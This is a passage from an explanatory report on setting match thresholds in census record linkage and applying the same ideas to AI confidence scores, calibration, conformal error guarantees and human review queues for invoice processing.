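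The live run was more lenient than the plan towards pairs that satisfied a rule but had a low score. The plan had clerks check all of them, but in the live run they normally stayed matched whatever their score. A pair went to review if one of its records also matched a different record, either under the rules or with a score above the threshold. Jaro's method would have picked the best combination of pairs in such a conflict, but ONS asked a clerk, who might discover that two of the records were duplicates of each other.

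ONS relied more heavily on the rules, so it had to be sure of each one. By the end it had 35 rules for matching people, and it judged that three produced too many false matches to be used automatically. Dropping them might have lost true matches that later stages would also miss, so ONS kept them and sent every pair they found to a clerk. An organisation can do the same with an AI system that is unreliable on one type of document, by treating its output for that type as a suggestion for a reviewer.

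Matching was still mostly automatic. Tomlin and Edwards report that the automatic match rate for people rose from 70% in 2011 to 93% in 2021.

### Estimating error rates with a model

Dasylva (2022) says that clerical reviews are best avoided because labelling is expensive, although Statistics Canada uses them to estimate the share of duplicates in its census. Armstrong and Mayda (1993), in *Model-based estimation of record linkage error rates*, note that calculating error rates from a model is easier than producing the manually matched samples that agencies typically use. However, the calculated rates can be badly wrong.

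In *Proposed Improvement in Computer Matching Techniques*, Belin used data from a 1986 test census in Los Angeles to test Fellegi and Sunter's method of setting a threshold. When the limit on false matches was 1%, about 6% of the accepted pairs were false. When the limit was one in a million, 0.7% of the accepted pairs were false. Belin attributed the gap to the assumption that fields are independent. Part of it may also arise because the limit is a share of non-matches, while Belin's figures are shares of accepted pairs.

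The US Census Bureau once set its thresholds by eye. Staff read down a printed list of pairs of records, ranked by score, and set the cutoff where the records in a pair began to look different. Clerks then had to review the accepted pairs to learn the error rate.

Belin's alternative reuses labels from an earlier linkage. The scores of the best candidate pairs form two overlapping groups, a large one of true matches and a small one of false matches. The earlier labels show how to transform the scores so that each group roughly follows a normal curve, and how much more widely the false matches are spread. The method then fits two such curves to the new, unlabelled scores. If λ is the estimated share of pairs that are false, and F and T are the shares of false and true matches that score above a threshold, then

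false match rate = λF ÷ (λF + (1 − λ)T)

Suppose 6% of the pairs are false, with scores centred on 0 and a standard deviation of 4, and the true matches have scores centred on 10 with a standard deviation of 1. At a threshold of 6, the agency accepts 6.7% of the false pairs and almost all the true matches, so the false match rate (the share of accepted pairs that are false) is 0.42%. At a threshold of 8, it accepts 2.3% of the false pairs and 97.7% of the true matches, and the rate is 0.15%. The agency can calculate the rate for every threshold and choose the lowest threshold with an acceptable rate.

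Belin tried the method on two test censuses. With labels from Los Angeles, it predicted a false match rate of 0.95% in St Louis at a threshold that matched about 71% of the file, and the actual rate was 0.76%. With labels from St Louis, it predicted 2.8% for Los Angeles at a similar match rate, and the actual rate was 0.5%. Belin and Rubin developed the method further in *A Method for Calibrating False-Match Rates in Record Linkage* (1995). They reported that it performed well on census data and, in simulations, slightly overstated false match rates on average.

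Later tests were less encouraging. Layne, Wagner and Rothhaas (2014), in *Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rate for the Person Identification Validation System*, applied the method to the system that the US Census Bureau uses to give each person the same anonymous identifier in every file. They took records already identified by Social Security number, hid the numbers, and had the software match the records again on names, birth dates and addresses. This gave them millions of labelled pairs without clerical work.

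For Medicare records matched partly on addresses, the model predicted a false match rate of 2.2%, but the actual rate was 0.004%. For a commercial file matched on names and birth dates, it predicted 1.7%, but the actual rate was 6.6%. If the estimates were always too high, they would only waste some clerical time, but because they can also be too low, they are no use for setting a threshold. Layne and colleagues concluded that the model didn't suit their data because the scores clustered in spikes that no transformation could turn into normal curves.

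In *A Case Study in Record Linkage*, Winglee, Valliant and Scheuren (2005) estimate error rates by simulation instead of with normal curves, using a method they call SimRate. They were linking medical visits reported by American households with the same visits reported by doctors and hospitals. They counted how often each field agreed, partly agreed or disagreed, both in pairs that the software had linked and in random pairs. For example, the dates matched exactly in 69% of linked pairs and 0.3% of random ones. They then generated 10,000 artificial matches with the frequencies of the linked pairs and 10,000 artificial non-matches with those of the random pairs, and scored them all. The share of artificial matches that score below a threshold estimates the missed match rate, and the share of artificial non-matches that score above it estimates the share of non-matches that the software would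 accept.

With a threshold of 1, SimRate estimated these rates at 5.2% and 9.0% for 1996, compared with 3.3% and 5.5% in a hand-matched sample. Winglee and colleagues think part of the difference arose because SimRate took its frequencies from the software's own links, some of which were wrong. SimRate can therefore show how the two error rates trade off as the threshold changes, but agencies need a hand-matched sample to confirm the size of those rates.

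Neither method removes the need for labelled data. The examples in *Automatically Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rates* (2007) suggest that estimating both error rates without such data is probably impossible in general.

### Fitting the threshold to the use

The medical survey's threshold would produce far too many false matches in a census. In the ONS trial, accepting 9% of the non-matches would have meant more than four million false matches. The survey's staff chose a low threshold because a higher one would have discarded useful data from doctors and hospitals. Afterwards, they had people review some of the doubtful links to see how much harm the errors did.

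Elections Canada, by contrast, decided that a false match is worse than a missed one. It links government records to its register of voters, and a false match can leave someone off the electoral list or put them at the wrong address. The next update often corrects a missed match. *Decision Rules and Error-Rate Estimation for Record Linkage Using a Probability Model* (Block, 2018) explains that the agency began with match weights but found their thresholds subjective, since a weight has no meaning outside the linkage. It switched to estimating the probability that a pair is a match, so that it could compare the chance of an error directly with the chance it would tolerate.

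Block's example is a pair much like the two Sarah Joneses: a Robert J. Smith and a Bob Smith with the same birth date and different addresses. The method takes all the pairs that resemble this one in everything except birth date, and measures how many of them agree on that too. Birth dates agree in 98.77% of true matches and, for a typical date, in about 0.01% of non-matches. If *r* is the share of the group that agrees, the share of the group that are true matches is

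(*r* − 0.0001) ÷ (0.9877 − 0.0001)

If 40% of the pairs that share a name also share a birth date, about 40% of the pairs are true matches, and a pair that shares both has a probability of over 99.9% of being a match. If the name is so common that only 0.05% of the pairs share a birth date, a fifth of those agreements are coincidences, and the probability drops to 80%. An agency with an error tolerance of 1% would accept the first pair but not the second, even though both agree on the same fields.

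The method assumes that non-matches share a birth date only by chance. This assumption fails for twins. It also fails for people with the same forename, who are more likely than average to have been born in the same year because names go in and out of fashion. The true match probabilities will therefore be somewhat lower than the calculated ones for some groups.

Elections Canada has clerks review some pairs whose names partly agree, but it considers it unrealistic to contact voters to settle doubtful cases. Similarly, Statistics Canada's CANLINK system uses an upper and a lower threshold when there is extra information to resolve the pairs in between, and a single threshold when there isn't (Krewski, Dewanji and colleagues, 2005). An accounts department could choose thresholds for each field in the same way. It might review doubtful amounts, which it can compare with a purchase order, and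 use a single threshold for a field it can't check.

### Resetting thresholds when the data change

A threshold that works for one file can fail on another. Layne and colleagues ran three files through the same name search with the same threshold. The false match rate was 0.26% for Medicare records, 0.71% for patients of the Indian Health Service and 4.18% for a commercial file. The commercial file gave only the month and year of birth, so different people were easier to confuse. In normal use, few records would reach this search because earlier searches would have matched the rest, but the researchers still suggested raising the threshold.

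Files can also differ from place to place and from year to year. For the 1990 US census, the best m- and u-probabilities varied widely across about 500 regions, and Winkler (2018) recalls that fitting them to each region reduced the review band by two-thirds. Winglee and colleagues tried to apply Belin and Rubin's method to the 1998 medical data using labels from 1996 and 1997. The survey and the matching rules had hardly changed, but the calculation did not converge, and they concluded that each year would need its own labels.

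ONS expected fewer scanning errors in the 2021 census than in 2011, but possibly more typing errors or missing answers, because most people would complete it online. It therefore tuned the software again on the new data instead of keeping the trial thresholds.

A firm that sets its threshold using digital invoices and later starts scanning paper ones is in the same position. It should label a sample of the scans before accepting any automatically, and label new samples of both kinds of invoice when it replaces the model that reads them.

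## Can an AI system's confidence be used like a match weight?

A match weight adds up evidence from named fields, so a clerk can see which ones raised or lowered it. An AI system might report 96% confidence that an amount on a blurred invoice is £1,780, but its confidence score has no such breakdown. A firm can still use these scores to decide which invoices to check if, on its own invoices, readings with higher scores are wrong less often.

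### Where the confidence comes from

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculate a probability for each possible next token. Developers can combine the probabilities of an answer's tokens into one score. If an amount consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.60, their geometric mean is about 0.77. The score measures how predictable the text was. It is lower when the model might equally well have written "1,780" or "1780.00", although both are right, and it can be high when the model copies the subtotal instead of the total.

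A user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, even when the provider doesn't reveal token probabilities. However, the position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that this percentage is itself generated text. A model can learn from its training data how people express confidence without learning how often its own answers are right.

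A judge is a separate model call that takes the question, the source and the answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. It sometimes uses the same model that produced the answer. Its estimate is usually generated text too.

Another option is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. Ten readings of £1,780 all come from one model and one image, so they are weaker evidence than ten matching fields and more like one field compared ten times.

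Finally, developers can train a small classifier on the model's internal state, the list of numbers the model computes as it processes text. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the log odds that the answer is right. A match weight is also a sum on a logarithmic scale, but its terms correspond to fields such as postcode and birth date, while the classifier may have 2,000 terms that a reviewer can't interpret. Training the classifier also requires thousands of answers that someone has marked right or wrong.

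### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose an AI system reads 1,000 invoices, of which 500 are clear and 500 are blurred. It reads 495 of the clear ones and 305 of the blurred ones correctly, or 800 in total. The table compares three confidence scores it might give.

| Score | Clear invoices | Blurred invoices | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.160 |
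| B | 99% | 61% | 0.80 | 0.124 |
| C | 100% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.166 |

Discrimination here means the chance that a randomly chosen correct reading has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. This measure is called AUROC, and a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, while 1 is perfect. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct reading and 0 for a wrong one. A lower Brier score is better.

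Score A is perfectly calibrated, because 80% of the readings with 80% confidence are right. But it is useless for routing, because it does not rank the invoices by how much they need checking. Score C is overconfident and has a worse Brier score than A, but a firm that uses it and sends the lower-scoring half to clerks will catch 195 of the 200 errors.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a formula that explains this:

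Brier score = reliability error − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability error is the average squared gap between a stated confidence and the accuracy of the cases that received it. Resolution is the average squared gap between that accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it rises as the score better separates correct cases from incorrect ones. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy and is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 here. Score A has no reliability error and no resolution. B has no reliability error and a resolution of 0.036. C has the same resolution as B, but its reliability error of 0.042 more than offsets that resolution.

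A firm can correct score C by checking a sample and replacing 100% with 99% and 90% with 61%, which turns it into score B. Score A can't be corrected this way. The correction matters if the firm sets its threshold by cost. Suppose an error costs £40, a check costs £4 and 1% of checked readings are still wrong. To minimise cost, the firm would accept readings with at least a 0.89 probability of being right. If it used score C uncorrected, it would accept the blurred invoices, which score 90%, although 39% of them are wrong. Splink's match scores in the census were overconfident in a similar way.

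Changing how a model expresses its answers can improve calibration while barely affecting discrimination. In *OmniMed-Jev*, Tang and Chen (2026) trained two versions of a medical model. One wrote its answers as text, from which they reconstructed probabilities, and the other scored a fixed list of possible answers. On 200 images of organs and tissues, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.26 for the text version and 0.08 for the fixed-list version. Resolution, a measure of discrimination, was similar, at 0.094 and 0.086. The fixed-list version also learned from more detailed labels, so the format may not account for all the improvement.

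### Comparing the sources on one workload

The most direct evidence on routing comes from Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*. They tested several kinds of score on 10,705 answers from a small Google model with two billion parameters. About 98.5% of the questions came from SQuAD, where each answer appears in a given passage, and the rest came from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. An automatic grader compared the answers with reference answers and marked 81% correct.

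Their main method was a linear classifier that takes 2,304 numbers from the model's final layer as input. For models whose internal state is not accessible, they also trained classifiers on the text of the passage, question and answer. They compared these classifiers with token probability, a stated score, the same small model acting as a judge, and Laya, a separate model built to return probabilities for yes-or-no decisions. The last three columns below show the share of answers that a firm could accept without review while keeping the accepted answers at least 90%, 95% or 97% accurate.

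| Source of score | Calibration error | Discrimination | 90% accurate | 95% accurate | 97% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on internal state | 0.22 | 0.88 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Classifier on text (random forest) | 0.30 | 0.80 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Token probability | 0.11 | 0.80 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Laya | 0.07 | 0.74 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Judge | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
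| Stated score | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The three scores with the smallest calibration error allowed the least automation at the 95% target. The stated score took 8 distinct values across the 10,705 answers, and the judge's took 13. When thousands of answers share a score, a threshold accepts or rejects all of them together.

The classifier on the internal state was poorly calibrated because its scores were too low. Alves and Vermeersch corrected this with Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from the raw scores to the observed accuracy. The calibration error fell from 0.22 to 0.006, and the ranking of the answers did not change.

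At the 95% target, this classifier left a review queue in which 43% of answers were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers. The best text classifier left a queue in which 24% were wrong, so reviewers would have spent most of their time confirming correct answers. Token probability had a discrimination of 0.80 when averaged over the answer alone, but 0.64 when averaged over everything the model wrote, including formatting and an explanation.

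These results come from one small model, and a larger judge would probably do better. The 164 TruthfulQA answers were too few to show which method worked best when the model had no passage to consult.

The advantage also shrank on new data. Alves and Vermeersch applied the same scores to six other question-answering datasets, on which the model's accuracy was 65%. The internal-state classifier's discrimination fell only from 0.88 to 0.83, but a threshold of 0.5, which had given 95% accuracy among accepted answers, now gave 88%. Even with a new threshold chosen on the new answers, the firm could automate only 20.7% of them at 95% accuracy. The other methods could automate at most 0.4%. Like SQuAD, all six datasets consisted of questions about passages of text, so a classifier trained on SQuAD might do even worse on invoices.

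### Stated confidence in larger models

Larger models can state their confidence more usefully, but they differ widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions. Guessing among the four options and always stating 25% confidence would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, although it was one of the newer models tested. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so these figures don't rank the models by calibration alone.

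In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested six models on a task closer to office work, asking each model 41 questions about synthetic finance and insurance documents, three times each. Given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave at least 90% confidence to all 123 of its answers, and 83% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave at least 90% confidence to 97 answers, of which 95% were right, and between 80% and 89% to another 20, of which 65% were right. Fable 5's scores would therefore give a reviewer some help, but GPT-5.6 Sol's would give much less. Sánchez's grader marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording, so the true overconfidence was probably smaller.

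A badly overconfident model can still rank its answers well. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical conjectures that it rated at least 50% likely to resolve. On 87 of them, its average stated chance of success was 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%. It solved four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. Discrimination was 0.71, although an estimate based on nine successes is rough. The stated chances were a reasonable guide to which conjecture to try first, but they greatly overstated how many the model would solve.

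### Learned rules for deferral

Unlike a confidence threshold, a learned deferral rule can take into account what the reviewer is good at. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, tested such a rule on 1,218 questions about the results of medical trials. Li registered the analysis before the model answered any of the questions. The reviewer was a larger model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, rather than a person.

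The simple rule deferred the answers whose top probability was lowest. When the simple rule and the learned rule each deferred 10% of the questions, both gave a combined accuracy of 93.35%. At 20%, the simple rule gave 91.7% and the learned rule 91.6%. Li detected no difference between the rules at any of the four deferral rates tested, and the 95% intervals ruled out a gain of more than about 0.4 percentage points.

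The learned rule had little room to improve accuracy. The small model, which Li had trained for this task, was right 92.7% of the time, and the larger model, which had no such training, 87.5%. The larger model succeeded where the small one failed on only 37 questions, and the reverse happened on 100. Even a perfect rule could have reached only 95.7%. When Li deferred 20% of the questions, accuracy fell below that of the small model alone. Human experts might leave more room for improvement, particularly if they are much better at some kinds of case than others, but a firm would need records of their mistakes to train the rule.

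The small model's confidence was useful even without deferral to Gemma. The error rate was 2.6% among the 80% of answers with the highest confidence, compared with 7.3% among all answers.

### Turning a score into a threshold with a guarantee

A firm can set a threshold for any score by testing it on labelled cases not used to train the model or the score. Suppose the firm wants at most 5% of accepted invoice readings to be wrong. Staff label 1,000 invoices and count the errors at three thresholds.

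| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 300 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 0.95 | 500 | 15 | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| 0.90 | 650 | 26 | 4.0% | 5.5% |

The observed error rate is below 5% at all three thresholds, but the sample may contain unusually few errors by chance. The upper limit allows for this. If the true error rate at the 0.95 threshold were 4.6%, a sample of 500 would contain 15 or fewer errors only 5% of the time. The limit, known as the Clopper-Pearson bound, is the 95th percentile of a Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k*) distribution for *k* errors among *n* accepted cases. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes choosing a threshold that keeps the bound within the target. Here the firm would choose 0.95.

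A stricter error target requires a larger sample. Even if every accepted reading in the sample is correct, the firm needs 59 readings to show that the error rate is at most 5%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for the 0.1% that ONS wanted.

Trying many thresholds on the same invoices makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. One of Alves and Vermeersch's text classifiers, for example, had a threshold chosen for 97% accuracy, but the accepted answers were only 94.2% accurate on data not used to choose it. The firm can avoid this problem by testing thresholds in a fixed order, strictest first, and stopping at the first failure, or by checking its chosen threshold on a fresh sample.

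Conformal risk control limits an expected loss instead of giving a bound that holds with 95% confidence. If the loss is 1 for each wrong reading that the firm accepts and 0 otherwise, the method picks the loosest threshold at which

(wrong acceptances + 1) ÷ (labelled cases + 1)

is within the limit. At the 0.95 threshold this is 16 ÷ 1,001, or 1.6%. But the denominator includes the invoices that go to clerks, so the figure is lower than the 3% error rate among accepted readings. Fellegi and Sunter's μ could mislead in the same way.

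The standard method doesn't directly apply to the error rate among accepted cases. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains that it was designed for losses that move in only one direction as the threshold changes. The error rate among accepted cases can rise when the threshold becomes stricter, if the readings that drop out are correct. That paper proposes a method for this rate whose guarantee holds approximately in large samples. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, offer one with guarantees for finite samples.

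### What happens when the data change

All these guarantees assume that the labelled cases and the future ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical pattern. A random sample of last month's invoices meets this condition for the rest of that month's invoices, but it may not for next month's.

The guarantee is also an average, so it can hide a group with a high error rate. Suppose 500 readings are accepted: 450 from digital invoices, with five errors, and 50 from scans, with ten errors. The overall error rate is 3%, but 20% of the accepted readings from scans are wrong. If scans later make up half the accepted readings, the overall error rate will rise to about 10.6%, even with the same model and threshold.

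A firm that knows how the mix has changed can reweight its old sample instead of labelling a new one. In this example, counting each scan five times and each digital invoice 0.56 times gives the correct 10.6%. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proves a guarantee for changed data when such weights are known. In practice they usually have to be estimated, and *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes that poor estimates won't restore the guarantee. Reweighting also fails if the new scans come from a worse scanner, because the old sample contains nothing like them.

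The system can change even when the documents stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) considers changes to the randomness of a model's output and to the numerical precision at which the model runs. Either change can invalidate the guarantee, although errors may increase, decrease or stay about the same.

A guarantee gives no warning of these failures, but the scores sometimes do. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) tested a conformal method that lists the plausible answers to each case. Empty lists should have been rare, but when the researchers calibrated the method on one dataset and tested it on another, the list was empty for at least 96% of cases. A firm could likewise watch for a jump in the share of invoices that fall below its threshold, which requires no labels. The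 share won't jump if the model misreads the new invoices with high confidence.

### Errors made with high confidence

Raising a threshold removes only the errors that score lower than the answers the firm wants to keep. If an error has the same score as thousands of correct answers, no threshold can separate it from them. In Li's test, the most confident 80% of answers contained 25 errors, and the most confident 35% contained none. To accept no errors, reviewers would have had to check about two-thirds of the answers.

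Models often state high confidence in wrong answers. When Sánchez mixed the relevant documents with irrelevant ones, the six models stated at least 80% confidence in 72% of their wrong answers. A provisional correction to the grading lowered that share to about 50%.

Asking a model the same question again often fails to expose its errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeated in all 15 further attempts at a question. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on science questions, disagreement between repeated answers had a discrimination score of 0.88 on errors that varied between attempts, but only 0.46 on repeated errors, slightly worse than guessing. The score for token probability fell from 0.82 to 0.63, and the score for a classifier on the model's internal state fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

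Reasoning before answering can make the problem worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of the same open model with reasoning switched on and off. On a set of 500 maths problems, reasoning raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched from 38% to 51% for the smaller model and from 30% to 49% for the larger. This chance rose in all ten comparisons across five test sets. The models made fewer errors with reasoning on, but the remaining errors looked more like correct answers.

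In the smaller model, turning on reasoning even reversed what a high token probability meant, from evidence that an answer was right to evidence that it was wrong. In record linkage, this would be like agreement on postcode starting to count against a match. Althoubi also trained a combination of six confidence signals, but it gained nothing on subjects outside its training data, so adding more scores from the same model offers little protection against such changes.

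### When a second method helps

A second method can catch confident errors if it usually gets those cases right. Suppose 500 accepted readings include 15 errors, and a second method flags 5% of the correct readings. If it also flags 12 of the errors, clerks review about 36 readings and three errors remain. If it often makes the first method's mistakes and flags only three of the errors, clerks review about 27 readings and 12 errors remain. The second method might have the same overall accuracy in both cases.

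The evidence on how often different models make the same mistakes is mixed. Tan and colleagues examined questions on which one model repeated the same error every time, and found that a larger model from another developer consistently made that error on only 9.6% of them. They then trained a classifier on the internal state of a second model as it processed the first model's answer. Adding this classifier raised discrimination on the Llama model's repeated errors from 0.79 to 0.87. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett, 2026) proposes a version that needs no training, which measures how low a probability the second model assigns to the first model's answer.

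Other studies found much more overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time, but many pairs agreed more often, and two closely related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports signs of shared confident errors between GPT-4.1 and Claude models, although from very few questions. In Sánchez's test, at least four of the six models failed on 47% of the questions that any of them got wrong, or on 14% after the provisional regrading.

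Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. Multiple-choice questions leave few ways to be wrong, so two models are more likely to make the same error. Tan and colleagues counted only errors that the second model also made consistently. A blurred amount on an invoice may be closer to multiple choice, because if the digit isn't an 8, it is probably a 3. In that case, checking the amount against the purchase order is safer than using a second model.

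A firm can measure the overlap by running both methods on labelled cases. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) counts how often two models give the same wrong answer, among cases where at least one is wrong. For routing, the more useful figure is the share of the first model's confident errors that the second method flags. Confident errors are rare by design, so measuring this share takes many labelled cases. If 3% of accepted readings are wrong, staff would have to check about 3,300 to find 100 errors for testing the second method.

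## How large should the review queue be, and which cases should enter it?

A threshold that makes sense for each case can still send reviewers more cases than they have time to check. The workload is simple to estimate:

hours needed = cases sent to review × reviews per case ÷ reviews per hour

In the ONS trial on the 2011 data, 66,637 pairs scored in the review band and satisfied no fixed rule. Clerks in the 2021 operation reviewed each pair twice, and one group of clerks in a rehearsal reviewed about 36.1 cases an hour. At that rate, reviewing every pair twice would take about 3,700 hours (66,637 × 2 ÷ 36.1). This is only a rough estimate, because the three figures come from different exercises.

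### Reviewer speeds and staffing

The speed is the least certain of the three. It comes from a July 2020 test, included in Shipsey and Edwards's strategy, in which researchers watched five clerks for a full day. Speeds ranged from 17.7 to 53.7 cases an hour, depending on the clerk and the task. The fastest clerk was comparing individual records. Household matching ran at 21 to 31 cases an hour, and searching for one person among up to 15 candidates ran at about 18.

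The 36 figure is the average for clerks who took breaks on a fixed schedule. Clerks who chose their own breaks averaged 19.5, which would raise the estimate from 3,700 hours to 6,800. But with five clerks and three tasks, the gap may be due more to who did which task than to the breaks. The fastest clerk also referred fewer cases to experts than the others, and the researchers had not yet checked that clerk's accuracy. A firm should time its own reviewers on its own documents and measure their errors at the same time.

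The review band was only one of ONS's queues. The next table applies the rehearsal speeds to the number of cases ONS expected in each queue, again with two reviews per case.

| Queue | Cases expected | Cases an hour | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful pairs of people | 66,637 | 36 | 3,700 |
| Partly matched households | 84,000 | 21 to 31 | 5,500 to 7,900 |
| People still unmatched | 65,000 | 18 | 7,300 |

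ONS had a team of 50 for the live operation, including nine experts and four supervisors, and finished within four weeks of receiving the last of the data. If the other 37 clerks matched for six hours a day, they had about 4,400 hours in those four weeks, plus any time spent on earlier deliveries. That is about a quarter of the total in the table, so the forecasts must have been too high. For example, ONS had expected about 60,000 survey records to remain unmatched at the end, as in 2011, but only 12,221 did.

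Two reviews per case is also a minimum. If the first two clerks disagreed, the pair went back for a third opinion, and experts rechecked about 15% of the matches. If clerks disagreed on 10% of pairs, the average could reach 2.25 reviews per pair, which would raise the 3,700 hours to about 4,150.

Clerks in the rehearsal took 10 to 30 minutes to get up to speed each morning, and they worked faster when successive cases were alike. The researchers suggested grouping similar cases to avoid some delays. An accounts department could do this by showing a reviewer all of one supplier's invoices together.

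Moving a threshold may save less time than it appears to. Raising the lower threshold from 15.5 to 17 in the trial would have removed 24,352 pairs from the review band. But it would also have added as many as 15,824 pairs that satisfied a rule but scored below the new threshold. The net saving could have been as small as 8,500 pairs, or about 470 hours, and ONS would have lost any true matches among the pairs it discarded.

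Better scoring can shorten the queue without that loss, as it did when the 1992 US Census of Agriculture searched its list for duplicate farms. *Overview of Record Linkage and Current Research Directions* (Winkler, 2006) reports that clerical work fell from three months' work by 75 clerks to 6,500 hours. The software alone found more duplicates than the clerks had found in the previous census, and duplicates made up 2% of the final list, compared with 10% five years earlier.

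The saving in hours was probably smaller than it sounds. In three months, 75 full-time clerks would work about 39,000 hours, but Winkler's other account gives 14,000 hours for the 1987 work, so the clerks presumably had other work too. By the lower figure, hours fell by just over half, while the share of records sent to clerks fell by only a third. If the two lists were about the same length, the clerks must also have spent less time on each record they reviewed.

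### Cases that keep arriving

Census clerks work through a fixed pile of pairs, but invoices keep arriving, so reviewers can't use a quiet morning to check the afternoon's invoices. Some of their time goes unused, and a queue forms at other times even if they have enough hours on average.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to people who review AI output:

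average wait = *U* ÷ (1 − *U*) × (1 + *V*) ÷ 2 × average review time

*U* is utilisation, the share of reviewers' time spent on reviews. *V* measures how much review times vary, and is their variance divided by the square of their average. The formula treats the reviewers as a single server and assumes cases arrive at random.

Suppose one reviewer checks an invoice in five minutes on average, or 12 an hour, and *V* is 1, a common textbook assumption.

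| Invoices an hour | Utilisation | Average wait | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 minutes | 0.5 |
| 9 | 75% | 15 minutes | 2.3 |
| 10.8 | 90% | 45 minutes | 8.1 |
| 11.4 | 95% | 95 minutes | 18 |

Increasing the load by about a quarter, from 9 invoices an hour to 11.4, makes the average wait six times as long. At 12 an hour, the backlog keeps growing. Planning for reviewers to be busy all the time therefore leads to a very long queue.

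Uneven review times make the wait longer. If every check took exactly five minutes, the average wait at 90% utilisation would be about 23 minutes. If nine checks in ten took two minutes and the tenth took 32, checks would still average five minutes, but the average wait would be about 95 minutes. A firm might therefore give the long cases a separate queue.

Sharing a queue shortens the wait. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, models requests for human approval as one queue with several reviewers. By its formula, ten reviewers who share a queue of 108 invoices an hour are busy 90% of the time, but the average wait is about three minutes because an invoice waits only when all ten are busy. If each reviewer handled a separate group of suppliers, the average wait would be 45 minutes.

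Real arrivals are often less even than the formula assumes. Suppose the reviewer normally gets 9 invoices an hour, but a large supplier adopts a new layout that the AI system reads less reliably, and the rate doubles to 18 for one eight-hour day. The backlog reaches 48 by evening. With spare capacity of only three invoices an hour, the reviewer needs another two days to clear it. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, study this problem and note that demand for review surges when the model has become less reliable and the reviews matter most.

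Errors that reviewers miss can also create more work later. In an illustrative calculation by Bartolucci and Vivo, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI it takes half an hour to review, plus a 15% chance of a long repair later, for an average of 51 minutes. If a task arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes by hand but 42 minutes with AI, because an occasional long repair delays the tasks behind it. The wait is shorter with AI only when more than about three tasks arrive every four hours. The firm therefore needs to count the time people spend correcting missed errors as well as reviewing.

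### What to do when the queue is full

The cost-based threshold was calculated with a fixed cost per review. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out that when reviewers' time is limited, the cost depends on the state of the queue, because each new case delays others. In the earlier invoice example, an error cost £200, a review cost £4 and 1% of reviewed readings were still wrong, which gave a threshold of 0.97. Suppose one more referral would delay the next 20 invoices by five minutes each, and an hour's delay costs £3 per invoice. The delay adds £5 to the cost of the review, so the threshold falls to 0.945.

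Wang and Rachev show that the best policy in their model is always to refer a case when its risk of error exceeds a threshold that rises with the backlog. They assume that the firm knows how reliable the AI currently is. If the AI gets worse, the higher risk is a reason to refer more cases, but the prospect of a longer queue is a reason to refer fewer. Their result that the firm should refer more holds only if the added risk outweighs the added congestion.

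Suppose 14 invoices an hour now need review and the reviewer can still check only 12. The firm can let the extra invoices wait, send fewer to review, or refuse some.

If they wait, the backlog grows by two an hour, or 80 in a 40-hour week. An invoice that arrives at the end of the week then waits for 80 ÷ 12, or nearly seven working hours. Letting them wait is fine for a temporary surge but not for a permanent one. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes capping the work reviewers receive in each period, and notes that the cap protects them from overload without limiting the backlog. If demand keeps growing and capacity doesn't, the share of cases that get a review has to keep falling.

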